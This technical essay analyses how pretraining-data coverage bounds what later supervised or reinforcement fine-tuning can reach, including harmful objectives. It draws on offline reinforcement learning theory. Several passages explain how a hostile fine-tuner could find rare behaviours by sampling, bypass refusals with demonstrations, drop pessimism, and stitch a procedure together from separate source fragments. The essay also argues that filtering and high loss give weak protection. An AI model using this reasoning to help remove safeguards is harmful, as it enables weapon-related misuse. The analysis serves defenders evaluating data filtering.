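# How pretraining data coverage limits or enables harmful objectives reached by later fine-tuning

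## Pretraining, fine-tuning and what coverage measures

In reinforcement learning theory, coverage measures how well a body of data represents the behaviour a learner would need for some goal. The idea is useful in AI safety because language models are trained in stages. A developer first trains a model on a large corpus of text with no particular goal, and someone else may later train it further towards a harmful one, such as answering requests for help with a weapon. If every goal required a corpus that covers the relevant behaviour, a developer could put some goals out of reach by choosing what the corpus contains. How far this holds depends on the method of further training, since some methods require much more of the starting model than others do.

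### Two stages of training

The first stage, pretraining, consists of predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really does follow receives more probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

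$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h} \pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})$$

Better prediction of each token therefore raises the probability that the model assigns to whole texts in the corpus. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether a chemistry lesson or a forum argument. It has not yet been trained to be helpful or to refuse anything.

Fine-tuning is further training on material chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, that material is a set of example prompts, each paired with the desired response, and the arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. Developers use supervised fine-tuning for refusal training, among other things, with examples that show a model declining harmful requests.

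Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning needs no written responses. The fine-tuner supplies prompts and a reward, which is a rule that scores a response. The model writes its own responses, and each update raises the probability of those that scored well. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, follows the gradient

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

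where $J$ is the average reward. The expectation runs over responses that the model itself produces. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, a batch with no correct response gives an estimated gradient of exactly zero, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out. The model learns nothing from that batch, however many responses it holds. In the experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a behaviour missing from the starting model never turned up in its samples and the reward stayed at zero.

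An outcome reward scores only the finished response, while a process reward scores each step. Process rewards take more work for the fine-tuner to provide but give the model more information.

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, but who can fine-tune one depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it by any method, on their own machines or rented ones. Renting has become easy; for example, *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a commercial service that fine-tunes open-weight models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, by supervised or reinforcement learning, with the customer's own data, loss function and rewards.

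When a developer offers a model only through an API, an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers, outsiders can fine-tune it only as far as the provider allows. Google Cloud customers can run supervised fine-tuning on Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. They can also train Gemini on pairs of responses marked as preferred and dispreferred, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, and of GPT-5 by invitation only. OpenAI is ending its own fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Open-weight models are harder to defend because no provider controls access to the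 weights, so protection depends more on what the model learned in pretraining.

### States, policies and the concentrability coefficient

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) gives the example of a patient's vital signs as the state and a choice of treatment as the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy that yields as much reward as possible.

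In the online form of the problem, the learner can build up coverage by trying actions and seeing what happens. In the offline form, it has only a fixed record of what some earlier policy did, such as a hospital's files, and it cannot test how another treatment would have turned out. As Steier puts it, an offline learner inherits whatever coverage the record has.

Measuring that coverage takes two quantities. The occupancy of a policy, $d_\pi(s,a)$, is the share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$ (many authors give later steps less weight). The data distribution, $\mu(s,a)$, is the share of the record that the same pair makes up. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

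$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Suppose a doctor wants to evaluate a policy that gives a certain drug to feverish patients, and this pairing would make up 20% of the policy's decisions but makes up 1% of the hospital's files. The ratio for this pairing is 20. The coefficient is the largest ratio across all pairings, so it is also 20 if every other pairing has a lower ratio, and a single underrepresented pairing can make it large. If the files never contain the drug together with fever, the coefficient is infinite, and without further assumptions no amount of such data guarantees an improvement. The smallest possible coefficient is 1, which means that the data have exactly the distribution the policy would produce, as with a record of expert demonstrations.

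Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that when there is only one state, the coefficient for always taking the best action $a^*$ is $1/\mu(a^*)$. If that action appears in one record out of a thousand, the coefficient is 1,000. Most of what follows about language models uses a version of this formula.

The coefficient $C^\pi$ is defined for one policy, so a bound on it is single-policy coverage. All-policy coverage is much stronger because it requires one bound to hold for every policy, or for every policy in some class under study. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) uses Go to show how hard this is to satisfy. Almost every position and move can arise under some policy, so the data would have to include nearly all of them. Spreading the data evenly over every position-move pair satisfies the definition, but the coefficient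 then grows with the number of possible states, and an enormous amount of data is needed.

All-policy coverage means the data will serve any goal chosen later, including harmful ones. Data without it can still cover a dangerous policy very well, because the policies it misses may be ones nobody would want. Judging whether the data supports a particular harmful objective therefore requires checking how well it covers the policy that would achieve it.

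A second summary of the same kind of ratio is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which takes an average where the concentrability coefficient takes a maximum. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours things that the reference policy rarely does. It is not symmetric, since the average runs over what $\pi$ does. Fine-tuners often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, to keep the model from drifting far from where it started. The fine-tuner sets the multiple and can set it to zero, so the penalty is a convenience for the person training the model and no obstacle to someone with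 bad intentions. (A third summary, the coverage profile, records how often the ratio reaches a given size $N$.)

### From offline data to language models

The vocabulary carries over to language models with few changes.

| Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, or the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | The whole response, or the next token |
| Policy | The model, as a distribution over responses |
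| Dataset without rewards | The pretraining corpus |
| Reference policy | The base model |
| Reward | Whatever the fine-tuner decides to score |

In the table, an action can be either a single token or the whole response. Huang and colleagues treat the whole response as the action, which makes the task a one-step problem in which the model receives a prompt, answers it and gets a score. This choice doesn't affect the concentrability coefficient, because the ratio for an unfinished response is a weighted average of the ratios for its possible completions and so can't exceed the largest of them.

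An ordinary offline dataset usually records how well each action turned out, but a pretraining corpus records only what people wrote next. The corpus is fully task-agnostic because the reward is specified later, and the person who specifies it may have no connection to the people who collected the text. All-policy coverage is impossible in this setting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and no corpus or model can give each of them an appreciable share of probability. Some objectives will therefore always be out of reach of a search, and safety depends on whether the dangerous ones are among them.

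"Coverage" can also describe either the data or the trained model. Coverage by the data is how often a behaviour appears in the corpus or the source it was drawn from, and coverage by the model is how much probability the model gives that behaviour. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *The Coverage Principle*. They argue that next-token prediction is unlikely to produce a model that covers a task unless the data already cover it, and that when the data do, the model tends to inherit the coverage with some loss. If a tenth of the responses in the data distribution are correct, a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in the model's coverage of the data can become a shortfall of $10\varepsilon$ on the task.

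A model's coverage can differ from its source's in either direction. Chen and colleagues consider a toy model with a single adjustable probability, which learns about an event that has some small chance $p$ in the source. If the training set holds $1/p$ examples, there is a chance of about 37% that the event never appears among them, and the best-fitting model then gives it a probability of zero even though the source covers it. Real language models also cover text that their training data lacks, because they generalise. They give some probability to sentences that no document contains, and may assemble an answer from parts scattered across many texts. Later training widens the gap further, since refusal training can make a response very rare in the released model without changing the corpus.

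Data filtering removes selected documents or tokens from the corpus, but a fine-tuner who searches by sampling interacts only with the resulting model. The number of deleted documents is therefore indirect evidence of what the fine-tuner could reach, and the model's behaviour is better evidence.

### What a rare behaviour costs

If a base model shows a given behaviour in response to a prompt with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ sampled responses on average to see that behaviour. Huang and colleagues measure a base model's coverage by averaging $1/p$ over prompts, where the behaviour is giving a best-scoring response. For a single prompt, this is the one-state coefficient $1/\mu(a^*)$ with the model in place of the data.

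To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the person needs $n$ draws such that $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$ that gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Best-of-N, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends on the same number. That number also gives a rough estimate of when reinforcement learning from an outcome reward will receive its first signal.

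If the person instead wants a model that always shows the behaviour, the closest such policy to the base model in KL divergence keeps only the responses that show it, in their original proportions. If the base model shows the behaviour with probability $p$, each of these responses becomes $1/p$ times as probable, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$.

| Probability under the base model | Average draws to see it once | Draws for a 95% chance | KL cost of always doing it |
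|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | about 3 million | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | about 3 billion | 20.7 nats |

Between the first row and the last, the number of responses the search needs rises a millionfold, while the KL divergence from the base model only triples. Three thousand responses take an afternoon, but three billion responses of 500 tokens each come to 1.5 trillion tokens to generate and score. A model 20.7 nats from its base is not unusual and nothing in the weights prevents it, so the rare behaviour is hard to reach because it is hard to find.

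Probabilities this small arise easily in long tasks. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in eight, it completes the whole task about once in a billion attempts. With an outcome reward, fine-tuning has no success to reinforce until one of those attempts succeeds. With a process reward for each correct step, the model can learn the steps one at a time, in about eight samples each, or 80 in all. The base model has the same poor coverage of the full response in both cases.

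With a written demonstration, the model doesn't have to find the behaviour by search. Suppose a simple model has one adjustable score for each response, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. One response, with probability $p$, earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. Under reinforcement learning, the slope of the average reward with respect to that response's score is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes as $p$ goes to zero. Under supervised fine-tuning on the same response, the slope of the log-probability is $1-p$, which is close to its maximum when $p$ is tiny. When $p$ is one in a billion, the supervised slope is a billion times as large. Someone who can write down the behaviour therefore hardly needs the base model to have covered it.

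The person fine-tuning the model must already have the demonstrations. This is easy when the goal is to change the model's manner, because a few examples of compliant answers teach it to stop refusing, and the examples need contain no secret. The requirement matters more when the goal is dangerous knowledge, since somebody who can write out the full answer to a question does not need a model to answer it. Such a person would want the training to carry over to questions whose answers they don't know, and how well it carries over depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Demonstrations get around poor coverage of a response, but they don't supply everything a better corpus would have. Reference text, such as textbooks or papers on the missing subject, can supply some of the rest.

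A defender who controls the corpus wants good coverage of wanted behaviour, so that honest users can bring it out with few samples and little training, and coverage of unwanted behaviour so poor that a search for it fails. These aims conflict wherever the two kinds of behaviour draw on the same material, as medicine and the making of pathogens do. All-policy coverage, the usual measure in theory, depends on the policy that the data cover worst, because a learner wants a guarantee for every goal. A defender instead has to worry about the harmful policy that the model covers best, because a person with harmful intentions can choose among goals and ways of reaching them.

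## What offline reinforcement learning proves about data collected without a goal

Theorists of reinforcement learning have mostly wanted a single dataset good enough for any goal that someone chooses later, which is what a defender against harmful fine-tuning would like to avoid. They have worked out how much data this takes and what goes wrong when the data cover less. Their proofs mostly concern learners limited to a fixed dataset, in environments far simpler than language, so the numbers don't transfer directly to language models. The form of the conditions that the data must meet does transfer, and this is bad news for the defender, because those conditions are the same whatever behaviour the reward favours.

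### One dataset for every later reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the first, an agent acts in an environment without reward and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary designed, and must find a good policy using only that record.

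The environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions in each state and $H$ steps in each episode. For each state and step, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then builds the dataset by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and running it for an episode. It uses the dataset to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The real reward is used only after this, when a planning algorithm combines it with those estimates.

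Jin and colleagues prove that, in an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes collected without a reward are enough to find policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any number of reward functions. A single reward known in advance requires about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. They also prove that any method that works for every reward needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is $S$ times the single-reward requirement, or a thousand times as much data in an environment with a thousand states.

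The resulting dataset has usable all-policy coverage. If some policy can reach a state with more than a small probability, no policy visits that state more than $2SAH$ times as often as it appears in the data. With 1,000 states, two actions and ten steps, that limit is 40,000. The algorithm can ignore the remaining states because no policy, harmful or benign, could reach them often.

This agent chooses where to go, whereas a pretraining corpus consists of whatever people happened to write. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to that situation. They start from a record that some existing policy left behind, with the rewards stripped out, and require only that it include every state a policy could reach. They then ask how many episodes $n$ the record must contain to serve $K$ different tasks, meaning $K$ different rewards,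 or to serve every possible reward:

$$n_K \approx \frac{H^2 \log K}{d_m\,\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{all}} \approx \frac{H^2 S}{d_m\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As before, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $S$ is the number of states. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall in an episode's total reward. The share of the record that belongs to its rarest state-action pair is $d_m$. Here $1/d_m$ takes the place of the concentrability coefficient, since no policy's ratio can exceed it. The formulas omit constants and some logarithmic terms.

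### What one more goal costs

A harmful task adds 1 to $K$, just as a benign one does, and this barely increases the data needed. Restoring one of the omitted terms changes $\log K$ to $\log K + \log(HSA/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten steps, 1,000 states, two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the second logarithm is 12.9. A thousand benign tasks add 6.9, for a total of 19.8. Adding one harmful task raises the total by 0.001, so the record would need to be about 0.005% larger. A million tasks would need about 35% more data than a thousand.

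The formula for a thousand tasks applies even to a hostile fine-tuner who picks the reward years after the data were collected. It requires only that the rewards not depend on chance features of the sample, and someone who picks a reward because they want the outcome meets this condition. The formula for every reward, which in the example requires roughly 650 times as much data, also covers rewards chosen to exploit errors in the record. A fine-tuner has no motive to choose such a reward, because their own training would fail on it.

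The argument applies only if the data contains the states and actions that the harmful policy uses. If the policy depends on a state-action pair that never occurs in the data, neither formula provides a guarantee. Data filtering is meant to create this kind of gap in coverage.

Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested goal-free data collection on simulated robots. Most of their agents received only an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The researchers then labelled the recorded steps with a particular task's reward and trained an offline algorithm on them. With 5 million steps, the best goal-free datasets did about as well on ten of 14 tasks as data from an agent that had pursued the task from the start. On one of the finger-control tasks, the scores were 977 and 978.

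The four exceptions all involved a walking robot, where goal-free data produced scores between 262 and 627 and task-specific data produced scores between 980 and 993. Walking requires a long sequence of coordinated movements, and an agent seeking novelty probably records few such sequences. Lambert and colleagues also reused single datasets for several tasks. Data collected for one task sometimes worked less well on a slightly different task than goal-free data did, though the results varied widely.

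### When the data cover only some policies

A person with one goal doesn't need data for every goal. But incomplete data can mislead a simple learner. Suppose one action appears once, with a reward of 1, and another appears 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.8. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose the first, based on a single result.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of anything the record says little about. Steier gives a version for tasks with several steps:

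$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{P}\hat{V}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. It equals the immediate reward $\hat{r}$ plus the average value $\hat{P}\hat{V}$ of the states that might follow, minus a penalty $\Gamma$ that shrinks as $(s,a)$ becomes more common in the data. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action seen $n$ times, the two actions in the example score 0 and 0.79, so the learner picks the well-tested one.

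Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single state and $N$ records, a pessimistic learner falls short of a comparison policy by at most about $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is the concentrability coefficient of that policy alone. They use the best policy as the comparison for convenience but note that any other would do, so the bound also applies to a harmful policy. To come within 0.1 of it, the learner needs about 200 records if $C$ is 2 and about 100,000 if $C$ is 1,024. They also prove that no algorithm can improve much on this rate once $C$ is at least 2, so poor coverage limits any learner that has only the recorded data.

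*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the general result that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy the data cover well, even when the data don't cover every policy well. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, a good one that makes up most of the data and a bad one that rarely appears. The policy that always takes the bad action has an enormous probability ratio relative to the data, but the good action is still easy to find.

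### Assembling a whole from separate parts

The definition of a state affects the coverage ratio and determines whether a learner can combine pieces of different episodes, which is known as stitching. For example, a dataset might contain ten-step episodes in which the acting policy went left or right with equal probability at every step, while the target policy makes one particular choice at each step.

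Suppose first that the reward for each choice doesn't depend on the other choices. The state then only needs to contain the step number. The target policy always makes the right choice, and the record contains that choice half the time, so the ratio is 2. A hundred episodes probably include none with all ten choices right, since that happens about once in 1,024 episodes. But they include about 50 examples of the right choice at each step, so the learner can combine what it learns at each step into a policy that gets all ten right.

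Now suppose the reward arrives only if all ten choices are right. The step number is no longer enough, because the value of the tenth choice depends on the first nine. The state must also record progress, although a single yes-or-no entry for whether every choice so far was right will do. The target policy always arrives at the tenth step on track and finishes correctly, whereas a recorded episode does so with probability $(1/2)^{10}$. The ratio for that last state and action is

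$$\frac{1/10}{(1/10)\,(1/2)^{10}} = 1{,}024$$

where 1/10 is the share of an episode that one step takes up.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general form. Their environment is a tree of depth $H$ with $A$ branches at every node, where one leaf gives slightly more reward than the others. Finding that leaf takes on the order of $A^H$ samples, even if the learner can choose the ideal data distribution or explore for itself. The environment itself therefore prevents any dataset of reasonable size from covering the problem. They also describe environments where coverage is much easier than it looks. If an agent sees endlessly varied images of a small number of underlying situations, some data distribution has a ratio no larger than the number of situations times the number of actions.

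Many real tasks have ratios between 2 and 1,024. Suppose nobody recorded a full ten-step attempt, but half the data is random five-step episodes from the beginning and the other half is random five-step episodes that start at the midpoint, with the first five choices already right.

| Record | When the reward arrives | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step random episodes | After each right choice | 2 |
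| Ten-step random episodes | Only if all ten are right | 1,024 |
| Five-step random episodes, half of them starting from a correct midpoint | Only if all ten are right | 32 |

Two hundred of these short episodes, a hundred from each starting point, have about a 92% chance of containing at least one success in each group. An ordinary offline algorithm can then join these successes into a ten-step procedure that appears in no episode. It learns from the second group that the correct midpoint is valuable, and from the first group how to reach it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success in full-length random episodes would require about 3,000 of them.

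A complete harmful procedure can be assembled this way if the record contains every part and each part ends where the next begins, matching in everything that affects later steps. Tasks whose stages end in standard intermediate products are likely to qualify, because one source can describe how to make the product and an unrelated source can describe how to use it. If a detail of step two changes what step nine requires, the two sources don't share a midpoint and their parts don't fit together. Deleting every document that describes a complete procedure makes no difference in the last row of the table, because that record never contained one.

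### Why coverage alone may not suffice

The results with a factor of $S$ are of little use when there are too many states to list. Practical methods use function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network estimates values and applies what it learns in one state to similar states. Theorists hoped that all-policy coverage and realizability would be enough for these methods. Realizability means that the model can represent the correct value function.

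Chen and Jiang conjectured that these conditions don't suffice, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They construct problems with two actions, two candidate value functions and coverage ratios of at most 16, in which any algorithm still needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples. With $10^{30}$ states, that is around ten billion samples to choose between two candidates. The difficulty comes from over-coverage, their term for data that includes states no policy can reach. These states create false correlations with the reachable ones, and the learner can't tell the two groups apart. They also prove a similar limit for data produced by real policies.

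A stronger condition, completeness, restores the guarantee. It requires that updating any candidate value function by one step of planning produces a function the model can also represent. With completeness and all-policy coverage, Chen and Jiang derive a sample size that grows in proportion to the concentrability coefficient and only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that even completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy. In their construction, the learner first chooses between two actions, one of which gives slightly more reward. The better action leads to a random state in one large group, and the other action leads to a random state in a second group. The value functions available to the learner don't distinguish the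 groups. One group leads to an ending where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to an ending where the learner would have to choose between two actions missing from the data, without knowing which one gives the reward.

The learner therefore has to find out which first action leads to the familiar ending. The data contains first steps into states in the groups and later steps out of them, but when the groups are large, it rarely contains both for the same state, so the learner usually can't connect the two steps. The number of samples required grows with the square root of the number of states, unless the small difference in reward is large enough to identify the right action with fewer samples.

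Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that, combined with completeness, make learning possible again. One is a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. Another is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty in language-model training, with success measured by the reward after the penalty.

These lower bounds are weaker evidence about language models than they may appear, because much of the difficulty comes from not knowing which state follows an action. When a language model writes a response, the next state is the text so far plus one more token, so the transitions don't need to be estimated. Chen and Jiang show that a learner that can correctly represent the environment's transitions and rewards needs no completeness condition. A fine-tuner who also supplies the reward knows the whole problem in advance and only has to search for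 a response that scores well. The difficulty of that search depends on the base model's probabilities. The bounds apply more directly to agents that use tools or deal with people, where the consequences of an action are uncertain.

### Agents that learned from the wrong reward

In all of these results the reward determines what the learner does with its data, but under some conditions the data can override the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on standard datasets after replacing all the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The tasks included three in which a simulated robot has to run forward (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah) and 15 in which a robot arm manipulates objects.

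The table gives results for ATAC, one of the strongly pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where an expert policy scores about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data come from a mixture of policies, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert behaviour.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
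| hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, an agent rewarded for doing the opposite of the task did the task better than an agent with the true reward. Imitation can't explain this, since a policy trained to copy the data scored 53.3. Some arm tasks showed similar results. In peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with its negative, while a policy that copied the data succeeded 58% of the time.

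Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of pessimism and biased data. When a hopper falls, the episode ends, and the researchers removed the final step of each fall from the data with wrong rewards. The moments before a fall therefore lead to states that are missing from the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives anything outside the data a very low value, so it avoids falling whatever the reward is. Longer episodes in these data also tend to be better, so an agent that stays within the data for as long as possible ends up running forward. Formally, the algorithm maximises the wrong reward subject to never leaving the data. The result is good if every policy that solves this constrained problem also does well on the true task, a property they call positive bias.

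The effect failed where the explanation predicts it should. Halfcheetah episodes all have the same length, so length does not indicate quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards on the medium-expert data did worse than the recorded behaviour. The medium-replay data contain many different ways to stay upright, and there the true reward made a large difference. The effect held on expert data, because the only way to stay within those data is to act like the expert.

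The scores may overstate the effect because the researchers tuned the degree of pessimism for every dataset and every wrong reward by checking performance on the true task. Someone who had only the wrong reward couldn't do that. Results also differed widely between algorithms. CQL, a popular one, scored 79.7 on the medium-replay hopper data with the true reward and between 1.9 and 7.6 with the wrong ones. But it scored only 4.4 with the true reward once the researchers removed the final steps of falls, so most of that drop had little to do with the reward.

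In a further experiment that resembles data filtering, Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a benchmark for safe behaviour, deleted every step that incurred a safety cost, and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The ATAC agents stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks, in one case exactly at the limit. On the four tasks that involve moving in circles, their costs were about three to six times the limit, because they reached unsafe states even though every step in the filtered data was safe.

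If these findings held for language models, a corpus of mostly benign text might weaken the effect of a harmful reward. The conditions for this look hard to meet, because the effect weakens as data become more diverse, and a pretraining corpus contains far more kinds of behaviour than a mixture of hopper policies. If harmful text remains in the corpus, a policy can also be harmful while staying within the data. Li and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, relabelling data with a better reward may not correct a social bias in it.

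### Why a hostile fine-tuner can do without pessimism

The person doing the training chooses whether to use pessimism. It makes sense for a hospital that can't test a treatment before using it, because a mistaken estimate could injure a patient. But someone with a model's weights can have the model produce an unusual response, score it, and discard it if it fails, which takes little computing time.

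With that ability, the penalty $\Gamma$ becomes a handicap. Steier explains that learners that can collect new data normally raise the estimated value of uncertain actions instead, so that they try those actions and learn their value. Nothing keeps an agent trained this way on a negated reward near the recorded behaviour. The fine-tuner could also keep a pessimistic algorithm but reduce the penalty, or add harmful examples to the data so that the record covers harmful behaviour. Foster and colleagues show that the gap between learning from a fixed record and learning by interaction can be arbitrarily large, so a guarantee that a record is insufficient gives no assurance against someone who can go beyond it.

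The advantage depends on being able to score new attempts. A program can check whether code runs or whether a response contains a refusal, but only a laboratory can establish whether a new biological protocol works. A fine-tuner without a laboratory can generate any number of protocols without learning which are correct. For that part of the task, they have to rely on what other people have already recorded, as in the offline setting.

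## How a base model's probabilities bound later training

A fine-tuner who has a model's weights and can score its responses still depends on the model producing something worth rewarding. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 quantify that dependence for rewards in general, including harmful ones. They help an attacker more than a defender because their guarantees of success hold for every reward, while their proofs of failure hold only for some.

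### Counting the responses a model misses

Because the concentrability coefficient is a maximum, one neglected response can make it enormous. Chen and colleagues replace the maximum with a share. For a target policy $\pi_T$ and a model $\hat\pi$, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_T \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

with the prompts $x$ drawn at random. This is the probability that a response from the target is at least $N$ times likelier under the target than under the model. A low value means good coverage.

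Suppose the target gives one fixed, correct answer to each of 100 questions. The model gives 97 of these answers with a probability above 1 in 1,000 each, and the other three with a probability of one in a billion each. The coverage profile at $N = 1{,}000$ is 3%, and a few thousand draws per question would produce nearly all of the 97. The concentrability coefficient is a billion, so a defender who looked only at the coefficient would badly overestimate how well the model resists a search.

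Chen and colleagues show that if the profile $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most a half, $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough for best-of-N to bring the average reward within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the target's. For $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 9,200 draws.

The guarantee holds because a person could imitate the target by drawing responses from the model and keeping each with probability $\pi_T/(M\hat\pi)$, capped at 1. If at least half of the target's responses are covered, each draw has at least a $1/(2M)$ chance of being kept, so $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws yield a kept response with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring draw, which scores at least as well as any response this procedure would keep. The argument doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so the guarantee applies equally to rewards for dangerous advice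 and for correct arithmetic.

The converse is weaker because it guarantees a shortfall only on some reward. For any model, target and $N$, there is a reward on which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The proof uses a reward that is nonzero only for responses at least $2N$ times more likely under the target than under the model. A real harmful reward is likely to be nonzero for a wider range of responses. Suppose the target always gives a set of instructions in one particular wording, and the model gives that wording a probability of $10^{-12}$. If a million other wordings would work as well and have the same probability, the model produces a usable one about once in a million draws, but the target's wording only about once in a trillion.

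### Why average loss is a poor guide

Developers routinely measure how well a model predicts text, and it would be convenient if they could read coverage off that measurement. One direction works. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution that the training data came from, Chen and colleagues show that for $N$ above $e$

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

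A small divergence therefore guarantees good coverage. But the profile is a probability, so the bound is uninformative when its right-hand side is at least 1, which happens when the divergence is at least $\ln N - 1$. For $N = 1{,}000$, this threshold is 5.9 nats.

Long responses easily exceed that limit because the divergence adds up over tokens. A model that differs from its source by 0.01 nats per token differs by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound then rules out complete failure only when $N$ exceeds about 60,000, and guarantees 90% coverage only when $N$ reaches about $10^{44}$ draws.

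The true coverage can be far better than that. A divergence of 10 nats could mean that every response is about 22,000 times less likely under the model than under the source. It could also mean that the model matches the source on 99% of responses and gives almost no probability to the remaining 1%, with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats each. In the second case, a search would succeed almost at once for most goals. High loss on hazardous text is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce it.

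### How a model inherits coverage from its corpus

Next-token prediction passes on the corpus's coverage because it penalises a model for giving too little probability to texts that the source produces. If a model makes a text 1,000 times less likely than the source does, its training score on that text is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, lower than the source's. A model that does this to 1% of a million training texts loses about 69,000 nats. It can recover only a limited amount on the other texts, since no model predicts data much better than the distribution that generated them. Training picks the model with the highest score, so it will not pick one with such a loss.

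Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a bound for the best-fitting model, assuming that the model class contains the true source. In rough form, with $n$ training texts,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{fine}}}{n} + \frac{K_{\text{coarse}}}{n}$$

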